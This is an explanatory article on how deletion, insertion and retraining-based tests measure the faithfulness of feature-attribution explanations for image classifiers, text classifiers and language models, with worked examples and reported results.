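# How well deletion and insertion tests measure the faithfulness of explanations for classifiers and language models

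## What do deletion and insertion tests measure?

Deletion and insertion tests check explanations of a machine-learning model's output. These explanations identify parts of an input, such as words in a review or pixels in a photograph, as the ones that mattered most to that output. A researcher removes those parts, or puts them back one by one into an emptied input, runs the model again after each change and records how much the output changes. If the explanation identified the right parts, the output should change early and by a lot. Researchers developed the tests on image classifiers in the 2010s, adapted them to text classifiers, and now run them on large language models too.

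A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a sentiment classifier computes the probabilities that a film review is "positive" or "negative", which add up to one, and predicts the more probable class. Most deletion and insertion tests track the probability of the class predicted for the intact input, even if that prediction was wrong, because people also want explanations of a model's mistakes.

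Deletion and insertion tests evaluate feature attributions, which are explanations that score each part of the input for its importance to the output. There are many methods for computing these scores. Occlusion removes each word in turn, leaving the others in place, and records the change in the probability. Gradient methods compute how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each part. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. Other methods use attention weights, the numbers inside a transformer network that set how much each word's representation draws on the others. These methods often give conflicting scores for the same sentence and classifier, so someone has to decide which one to believe.

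### Faithful, or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led the model to its prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they were most concerned about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

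Even if an explanation helps people make better decisions, that is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

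### Why there is usually no answer key

Many datasets include human annotations of the words or image regions that justify an answer. Comparing an explanation with these annotations tests whether it matches what a person would have used, which may differ from what the model used. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognised the car partly by the road, an explanation that highlights the road is right, but it would score lower when compared with a human-drawn box around the car.

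*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) used a subtler case, handwritten digits. A 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks a stroke on the left, so a good explanation for a "3" may have to highlight the blank space where that stroke would be. A person asked to mark the evidence for a "3" might mark the whole digit instead.

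Even a poor match between an explanation and careful annotations is hard to interpret. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Evaluating XAI*, a university lecture, pointed out that such a comparison tests the model and the explanation together. A poor match may mean that the explanation is wrong about the model, or that it correctly describes a model that uses the wrong signals. Experts cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting the explanation either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observed, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

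Removing inputs is the most common proxy for faithfulness. An attribution is in effect a claim about the model, and anyone can check its consequences without annotations. Removing the word that mattered most should weaken the prediction, while removing a word that hardly mattered should barely change it. Jacovi and Goldberg called such checks "stress tests".

### The deletion and insertion curves

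This invented example, including its numbers, illustrates all the standard measures. A sentiment classifier assigns "The plot is dull" a probability of 0.95 for the class "negative". One attribution method ranks the words, from most to least important, as *dull, plot, is, The*. Another ranks them in the reverse order.

Removing words in the first order lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, then to 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50. In the second order, it goes from 0.95 to 0.95, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.50. Both runs start with the same sentence and end with an empty input, for which the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.50. They differ in when the probability drops, and in the first order most of the drop comes when the first word is removed.

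Samek and colleagues set this procedure out for images. They divided each picture into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by importance and overwrote them in that order with random values, measuring the classifier's score after each step. They stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the picture. Their summary of the resulting curve was the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is the average drop in the prediction over the removal steps. In the form that Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use, it reads:

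AOPC = (1/N) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its *i* most important parts) ], summed over *i* = 1, …, N

Here f(x) is the model's output for the intact input and N is the number of parts. For the first ranking, the four drops are 0.40, 0.43, 0.45 and 0.45, which average 0.43. For the second, they are 0.00, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.45, which average 0.13. A higher average is better, so the first ranking does much better on this test.

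The original formula from Samek and colleagues counts the untouched input as step zero, with a drop of zero, so it divides by one more than the number of removals. With that formula, the scores in the example are 0.35 and 0.10. The order of the two rankings stays the same, but a reader who compared 0.43 from one paper with 0.35 from another would mistake a difference in formulas for a difference between explanations.

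A single AOPC value is also hard to interpret on its own, because removing almost anything from an input can lower the prediction somewhat. Samek and colleagues therefore reported their results relative to a random baseline, the score for removing patches in random order. On one of their three image collections, maps computed from gradients did worse than this baseline.

Petsiuk and colleagues summarised the same kind of curve by the area *under* it, and added a second curve that runs in the other direction. In the deletion test, they record the probability for the whole image, then repeatedly set the next batch of most important pixels to zero and record the probability again, until no pixels are left. They then plot the probability against the fraction removed and measure the area under the curve. A sharp early fall leaves a small area, so a lower area is better. In the invented example,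 the areas are 0.57 for the first ranking and 0.88 for the second.

The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the true pixels, most important first. A good explanation makes the probability climb quickly, so a large area under the curve is good in this test. For the sentence, inserting *dull* into an empty input raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, and the other three words together add only 0.05. These are the probabilities from the second deletion run in reverse order. As long as the tester empties inputs the same way in both tests, the insertion curve of a ranking is the deletion curve of the reversed ranking, read backwards. The two tests still measure different things for a given ranking, because deletion tests the model without the parts ranked most important, while insertion tests it with only those parts.

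Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests to compare their attribution method, also called RISE, with older ones on ImageNet photographs. With the network ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, while the gradient-based method Grad-CAM had 0.123 and 0.677. RISE did better on both tests, though by only 0.015 on deletion.

### What it means to remove something

To remove a pixel from an image, a tester has to replace it with something else. The method of removing part of an input is called the removal operator. For images, common choices are black, grey, random noise and blur. In text, a tester can delete the word and close the gap, replace it with a special mask token, or substitute other text. Edin and colleagues used the mask token for every model except the language model GPT-2, which doesn't have one. For GPT-2, they used the end-of-text token.

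Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion because it has fewer sharp edges than a plain grey one. On a grey canvas, the shape of the restored patch can itself affect the prediction. For example, an oval patch may lead the classifier to report a balloon. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

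Covert and Lee told their students that whether one tracks the probability, its logarithm or the accuracy should matter little. But the choice of removal operator can make a big difference.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Text researchers mostly use a pair of measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. The measures apply to a rationale, meaning the snippets of text that an explanation names. Writing p for the probability of the class the model originally predicted:

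comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means removing the rationale took away something the model was using. Low sufficiency is also good, although the name suggests the opposite, because it means the rationale alone nearly restores the prediction. If the rationale is the word *dull*, its comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and its sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. If the rationale is *The*, the values are 0.00 and 0.45.

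Attribution methods score every word but don't select which ones form the rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues had to choose how many of the top-scoring words to include. One option was to use the average number of words that human annotators had marked in that dataset. The other, which avoids depending on a single cut-off, was to take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They called these averages AOPC as well.

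Their film-review results show the measures at work, and also how far faithfulness and plausibility can part company. They scored three attribution methods and random word scores on one classifier:

| Word scores from | Match with human-marked evidence (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
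| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's words overlapped with the human evidence barely more than random words did, yet removing them weakened the prediction most. Attention matched the human evidence best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, excluding the random baseline, so a researcher grading by human agreement would have chosen attention over LIME.

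Both measures can also be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's average sufficiency was −0.154, so the classifier was on average more confident when given a handful of words from a passage than when given the whole passage. Taken literally, this score is better than perfect, but it is at least as likely to be a sign that the model behaves oddly on fragments of text.

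"Sufficiency" has a second meaning. Edin and colleagues compute it by removing words from least to most important until none are left, and averaging the drops. For the ranking that starts with *dull*, this gives 0.13. Averaging the drops when only the top one, two or three words are kept, which is closer to what DeYoung and colleagues do, gives 0.02 for the same ranking. Lower is better in both cases. Most of the gap comes from the last step of Edin and colleagues' method, when no words are left and the drop is 0.45 for any explanation.

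### Flips and correlations

Some measures are based only on whether the predicted class changes, not on the size of the drop. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) uses two of them. The first is the share of test inputs whose predicted class changes when the most important word is removed, and higher is better. The second is the fraction of words that must be removed, in order of importance, before the class changes, and lower is better. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) sets this fraction to 1, the worst value, when no amount of removal changes the class.

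Flips are easy to understand and match what a user of a classifier sees, but they miss changes in probability that leave the predicted class the same. In the invented example, the probability of "negative" never falls below 0.50, so the class never flips under either ranking, and both measures give the good and bad explanations the same worst possible score.

Correlation measures, at the other extreme, use every word. The tester removes one word at a time, restoring it before removing the next, and checks how well the resulting drops correlate with the importance scores. The rank version compares only the two orderings, and runs from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) includes it among five faithfulness measures for ChatGPT. Suppose that removing *plot* alone takes the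 example sentence to 0.93 and removing *is* alone takes it to 0.94. The single-word drops are then 0.40 for *dull*, 0.02 for *plot*, 0.01 for *is* and 0 for *The*, and the two rankings score 1 and −1. Occlusion scores 1 by construction, because its importance scores are these same drops.

Side by side, the measures treat the two rankings like this:

| Measure | Good when | *dull, plot, is, The* | *The, is, plot, dull* |
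|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the deletion curve | low | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Area under the insertion curve | high | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| AOPC | high | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top word | high | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Sufficiency of the top word | low | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Class flips without the top word | yes | no | no |
| Fraction of words removed before a flip | low | 1 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with single-word drops | high | 1 | −1 |

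The "good when" column can differ between papers, so it needs checking in each one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) runs deletion and insertion tests but plots the probability that the predicted class has flipped, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues plot the probability of the class itself. This reverses both scales, so in Huang and Chan's tables a high deletion area is good, and so is a low insertion area.

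The measures agree less on real sentences than they do in a toy example. Chan and colleagues applied four attribution methods to a classifier's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME was the best of the four and occlusion the worst by the fraction of words needed to flip the prediction, but their positions were reversed by sufficiency.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) pointed out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that the deletion and insertion areas depend only on how an attribution ranks the features. An attribution that gives *dull* 97% of the importance and one that gives it 40% get identical scores if they rank the words in the same order, although a reader would interpret them very differently. Gomez and colleagues proposed correlating the importance scores with the change in the prediction at each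 step. For six attribution methods on bird photographs, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.57 when they masked the image and between −0.12 and −0.04 when they restored it. On this evidence, the size of an importance score is a much less reliable guide than its rank.

### What the tests take for granted

All of these measures use the model's behaviour on altered inputs as evidence about its behaviour on the original. This works only if the model handles the altered inputs in its normal way. A review cut to "The plot is", or a photograph with grey holes, may be out-of-distribution, that is, unlike anything in the model's training data. The prediction may then drop because the input is unnatural, not because of the content that was removed.

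The tests also need the prediction to change gradually as words are removed or inserted. In the example, the small drop from 0.55 to 0.52 is enough to rank *plot* above *is*. If the probability had stayed at 0.95 through several removals and then dropped sharply, the order of the words removed before the drop would not have affected the score. This matters more for longer texts. Huang and colleagues remark that the effect of removing one word from a long sentence is an ill-posed question even for a human reader.

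Finally, an importance score for each part makes most sense if the parts affect the output separately. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, without endorsing it. Edin and colleagues describe a small model for which it fails. The model has four inputs, each present or absent. It outputs 0.7 if at least one of the first two is present, and adds 0.3 if at least one of the last two is. With all four present, the output is 1.0. Removing any single input leaves the output at 1.0, because the other input in its pair is still present. Occlusion would therefore score all four inputs at zero, and the first step of a deletion test would show no drop, whichever input was removed. Ordinary prose has many similar redundancies, such as when a reviewer calls a film dull and then calls it tedious in the next line.

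### From a class to a string of words

The discussion so far assumes a model that returns class probabilities. BERT, the language model used in many of the text experiments, meets this assumption well. It is an encoder-only model, a type that *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as reading text in both directions at once and suited to comprehension tasks. Researchers add a small classification layer on top and train it for the task.

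Most chat models are decoder-only. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generate it one token at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one and appends it. This repeats until the system picks a stop token. Because each token in the output has its own probability distribution, a researcher has to decide what counts as "the prediction" before running a deletion test.

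One approach is to make the language model behave like a classifier. Huang and Chan instructed Llama and Mistral models to reply to a review with the single word "Positive" or "Negative", so that the probability of that one token can serve as the class probability. For Llama, they also appended the formatting tokens that open the model's reply, because without them the model might have answered in another form and disrupted the deletion and insertion runs. Open-ended tasks, such as continuing a biography, have no class to track, so Huang and Chan compared the whole distribution for the next token before and after the change to the input.

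Researchers who can use a model only through a company's interface may not see token probabilities. In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write its prediction as a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. A typical reply was "(1, 0.8)", meaning positive with confidence 0.8. They then used the written confidence in the formulas above as if a classifier had computed it. But the model generated 0.8 as text, and it need not match the probability the model gave to the token "1". Huang and colleagues judged these written predictions too coarse for the standard measures to work as they had on BERT. Coarse predictions are one reason scores on chat models can stay nearly flat.

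The model sometimes refused to rate a review with words missing, so the prompt told it that the sentence did not have to make sense. In one of the two prompt formats, the model wrote an importance score for every word before giving its class and confidence, so the text it used to make the prediction already included the explanation. Each run on a shortened review therefore produced a new explanation, and a change in confidence could come from either the missing word or the new explanation.

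## What goes wrong when a classifier sees inputs with parts removed?

When the predicted probability falls in a deletion test, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the model lost something it relied on or reacted to an out-of-distribution input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs alone can lower a classifier's accuracy. They used ResNet-50, which classifies 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy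 came from the images looking unfamiliar.

Unfamiliar inputs can also produce high confidence. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a handwritten-digit classifier that gives 91% confidence to an image of random noise. A probability that stays high during a deletion test may therefore be as uninformative as one that falls.

Text classifiers have the same weakness. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in the ordinary way and then masked every word of the test inputs. Because this left only the length of the text to go on, the models should have predicted the most common class every time, but they performed worse than that baseline.

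### Why the problem remains for a single trained model

Hooker and colleagues argued that when a classifier's output changes after parts of its input are removed, a tester cannot tell whether the cause is lost information or the unfamiliarity of the altered input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) considered this argument incomplete in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They pointed out that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the change in output. Asking what the output would have been if the altered text were familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

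Hase and colleagues argue that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data about which words count as evidence. But the training data hardly constrain the model's output on unfamiliar inputs, so that output depends heavily on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings. The score then doesn't mean what readers think it means. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

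They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with the mask token and records the drop in probability. Each importance score is therefore the probability for the word minus the probability for a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in training. Suppose two such models, trained from different random seeds, both give "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90, the importance of "dreadful" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although the models agree about the word itself.

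This problem affects explanations as well as their evaluation. Occlusion and LIME compute attributions from altered inputs, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency also use altered inputs to evaluate those attributions. An attribution that reflects a quirk in how the model handles mask tokens can therefore score well on a metric that depends on the same quirk.

To see how much this matters, Hase and colleagues trained BERT classifiers in two ways. Half had ordinary training. For the other half, they added a second copy of every training example with 50 to 95% of its words hidden at random, keeping the correct label. They call this counterfactual training. It lowered accuracy on intact text by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and raised accuracy on text with missing words by up to 22.9 points. They then scored the same explanation methods on both kinds of model. These are some of their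 results, in percentage points, for SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another:

| Explanation method | Sufficiency, ordinary model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
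| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |

Integrated gradients averages the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Anchors looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary models but worse sufficiency after counterfactual training.

The last row is more worrying. Random search tries up to about a thousand random sets of words and keeps whichever scores best. On the ordinary models, it found fragments that left the classifier slightly more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find fragments that push the confidence to 0 or 1 when the fragments are unfamiliar to the model. On BoolQ, the yes/no question dataset, counterfactual training reduced the comprehensiveness of random search from 55.78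 to 31.62. Some of these changes may arise because the two kinds of model rely on different words, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

### Eleven ways to blank out a photograph

If the altered image affects the score, the choice of replacement for the removed pixels should too. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Back to the Baseline* on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They scored 14,000 explanations from a dozen or more attribution methods, using 11 replacements. These included single colours (such as black, a random colour or the dataset's average colour), random noise, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image with part of its frequency spectrum scrambled.

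The deletion rankings changed greatly depending on what replaced the removed parts of the image, so a researcher could choose a replacement that made a favoured method look good. The insertion rankings were much more stable. But Picard and colleagues also measured how far each altered image lay from the training images in the network's internal representation. They found that 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

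Insertion starts from an entirely blank image, which is unlike any training photograph. According to Picard and colleagues, the methods that do best are those that make the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps, and these are much the same methods whatever the blank looks like. A stable ranking is therefore not a sign that insertion measures faithfulness. The stability may not extend to other networks either. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, insertion was less stable than on the ResNet, and deletion was just as unreliable.

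The disagreement over deletion does not require a complicated network. Take a model that computes 2a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 0.2, and setting b to zero lowers it by 0.9, so b is the more important input. Now suppose the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead. On average, noise in a shifts the output by 1.0 and noise in b shifts it by 0.5, so a matters more. Picard and colleagues prove the general version for linear models. With zero as the replacement, the best possible deletion score goes to methods that rank inputs by weight times value, which include occlusion, integrated gradients and RISE. With added noise, the best ranking depends on the weights alone, and they name plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, as the optimal methods. (Noise with a positive average raises the output wherever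 the weight is positive, so the optimal order actually runs from the smallest weight to the largest, the reverse of the order they give. The dependence on the replacement is unaffected.)

Both rankings of a and b are correct, but they measure different things. Replacing an input with zero measures what it contributed compared with its absence, while replacing it with noise measures how sensitive the output is to it. People who choose a replacement are therefore also choosing what the test measures, often without meaning to.

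Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement for deleted parts of an image that removes information and keeps the image close to the training data. None of the 11 replacements did both, and those that removed more information generally moved the image further from that data. Some did not reliably remove information. When the researchers filled a whole image with one of the standard replacements, the network often still predicted a class with high confidence, so a grey square that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for a network.

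Realistic fillings have a different problem, which is that they can put back the evidence the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a faithful explanation marks the snow. A generative model used to fill in the marked region will add more snow, the classifier will still predict "husky", and the correct explanation will get a bad score. Picard and colleagues instead used optimisation to construct an image for which the network's second-to-last layer is all zeros, and used that as the replacement. It gave a better trade-off than the standard replacements. However, constructing it requires access to the network's internals, and each network needs a different replacement image, so deletion scores for two networks no longer come from the same test.

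The accuracy of text classifiers also depends on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared the accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. On SST-2, a film-review dataset, replacing the words' internal vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did.

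### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed changing the model to suit the altered images. Their procedure, remove and retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution.

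The first test compared accuracy with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. It removed the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones remained to be removed.

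Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, another gradient method, all did worse than removing random pixels, at every removal level and on all three collections of real photographs. They were also no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. Without retraining, the same three methods had seemed to work. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two of the more elaborate methods, clearly beat random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from noisy copies of an image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

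ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats, which required 120 training runs. This was too many for ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

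### How retraining distorts the result

A network retrained on altered images can exploit any clue in them, including the shape of the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the tester blanks it out, which leaves a hole on that side. The retrained network learns to use the hole's position to find the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

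They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the pattern of removed pixels and x′ the altered image:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels once the pattern of removed pixels is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the pattern by itself. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero whenever the pattern is plainly visible in the image, as when every removed pixel has the same reserved colour.

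Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with noisy estimates that make the pattern hard to recover. They found that retraining hardly changed the results with this filling, so they dropped it and cut computation by up to 99%. The rankings from their method, ROAD, also depended less on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry attributions.

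Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found another reason why ROAR underrates explanations. Many methods give negative attribution scores to parts of the input that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts first, so parts with strongly negative scores remain, and these can be very informative. For example, part of a kite may raise the network's raw score for "kite" a little and its raw score for a rival class a lot. This lowers the probability of "kite", so the part gets a negative attribution score, but a retrained network can still use it to recognise the kite.

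When Cai and colleagues ranked features by the absolute value of their scores, integrated gradients did better than random removal. This casts doubt on the finding that such methods are no better than chance. Similarly, when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of their three basic methods in the original experiments, which also discards the sign, all three moved from below the random baseline to slightly above it. Squaring alone did not account for the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

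Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, so that a good explanation leads to high accuracy after retraining. To save time, they fine-tune only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual training time, which is about 100 times faster. But if the shape of the kept region reveals the class, accuracy rises, which raises the explanation's score, whereas the same kind of leak lowers the score when the top-ranked features are removed.

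Redundant words can also make a correct explanation look wrong. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier may rely only on "great". If the tester masks that word throughout the dataset and retrains, the new model can learn to use "liked", so accuracy barely falls even though the explanation was right. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, solved this by recomputing the explanation after each round. They mask the top 10% of words, retrain, use the attribution method to rank the remaining words for the new model, then mask another 10% and repeat. "Liked" then ranks at the top and is masked in the next round.

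The score for each run was the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. A score of 0 means no better than random masking, and 100 means that accuracy falls at once to its level with everything masked. On a set of long, repetitive clinical notes about diabetes, only the recursive version showed plain gradients to be faithful.

No method was best for every model and task. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −13.9 with an LSTM, an older type of text network, and 56.7 with RoBERTa. On a synthetic reasoning task, it scored −27.9 with RoBERTa. To choose a method, researchers would therefore have to repeat the test for each new model and task.

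Recursive ROAR still leaks information about the label. If the tester masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that in their test such leaks can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. A good score is therefore stronger evidence of faithfulness than a poor score is of unfaithfulness.

None of these refinements changes the fact that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations, a more basic problem that Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. The retrained network has the same architecture, but it may have learned to use different features because the original ones were removed. ROAR can therefore indicate how well an explanation method tends to work for a type of network on a dataset, but not whether to trust a particular explanation of a deployed model's decision.

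### Fine-tuning on random gaps

Retraining leaks information about the class because the explanation determines where the holes are. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly placed holes, which carry no information about the class. The same copy can then be used to test every explanation method. The test also removes no more of an input than training did. If training removed at most 10% of an image and an explanation marks 40% of it, the test removes a random quarter of the marked pixels, or 10% of the image.

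To compare metrics, the researchers needed explanations whose relative quality was known, so they took a reasonable attribution and replaced more and more of it with random noise, in six steps from 0 to 100%. A good metric should rank the noisier versions lower. The table gives the correlation between the amount of noise and the drop in accuracy when the marked pixels are removed. A perfect metric scores −1, and a positive value means that noisier explanations tend to get better scores.

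| Images and attribution method | Plain deletion | ROAR | Limited random removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain deletion and ROAR ranked the explanations almost backwards. F-Fidelity did best overall, but in three of the four rows, removing fewer pixels fixed the ranking without fine-tuning. When the researchers kept the marked pixels and removed others, all four metrics ranked the explanations correctly.

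F-Fidelity needs much less compute than ROAR, but it also evaluates a substitute for the original model. The fine-tuned copy starts from the original weights, so it is probably closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, but it may not use the same features.

Qiu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a separate detector to estimate how normal each altered image looks. They then multiply the model's confidence by that estimate. This corrects for unwarranted confidence, as when a digit classifier is sure about random noise. It is less suited to cases where confidence drops merely because the image looks odd, since multiplying by a number below one lowers it further.

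### Models trained to accept masks

A retrained substitute is unnecessary if the developer trains the deployed model to handle masked inputs. Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training does this for a few fixed proportions of missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar extended the idea to any proportion. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the words, from 0 to 100%, in each text in the other half. The tester can then run the recursive test on the deployed model without retraining it.

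A statistical test of whether the masked inputs had become familiar compared the model's internal activations on them with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. It flagged masked inputs as out-of-distribution for ordinary models, but hardly ever for models fine-tuned with masks. Passing such a test does not prove that an input is familiar, but earlier retraining methods had assumed familiarity without testing for it. Masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on intact text across 16 datasets.

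Occlusion and a related search method scored highest for faithfulness. On SST-2, a version of occlusion that distinguishes words that support the prediction from words that oppose it scored 171 on the scale from recursive ROAR. Integrated gradients scored 106 with this distinction and 45 without it. Scores can exceed 100 because removing only the supporting words can push the model into the wrong class, which is worse than having no words at all. Occlusion also benefits from using the same masks as the test, as Picard and colleagues' proof would suggest.

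The main drawback is that the model must be trained this way, and an auditor who receives a finished model cannot retrain it without turning it into a different model. Training also takes somewhat longer, and with the larger RoBERTa it sometimes failed on two synthetic tasks. The method relies on the mask token that models like BERT and RoBERTa learn in pre-training, so it does not transfer directly to the decoder-only models behind chatbots.

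### When unnatural inputs are fair probes

One could object that this effort is misplaced, since a trained model is a fixed function that returns an output for any input, and odd inputs are a good way to study it. Hase and colleagues concede the factual part of this objection: when a tester masks a word and the probability drops, the masking caused the drop.

The reply holds if the conclusion is only about how the model responds to that change. It also holds when the model will receive similar inputs in use, such as partly covered photographs or truncated messages, or when it was trained on inputs with gaps. It fails when someone concludes that the model relied on the word when processing the intact text. In the dictionary example, the two models responded differently to a mask token, but we can't infer from that difference how either had learned to read "dreadful".

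Zheng and colleagues suggest masking random parts of the input at several rates and checking whether accuracy falls much. If it doesn't, they recommend the plain deletion test over their own. Their text classifiers passed this check, and on SST-2 and BoolQ the plain test ranked increasingly noisy explanations in almost exactly the right order.

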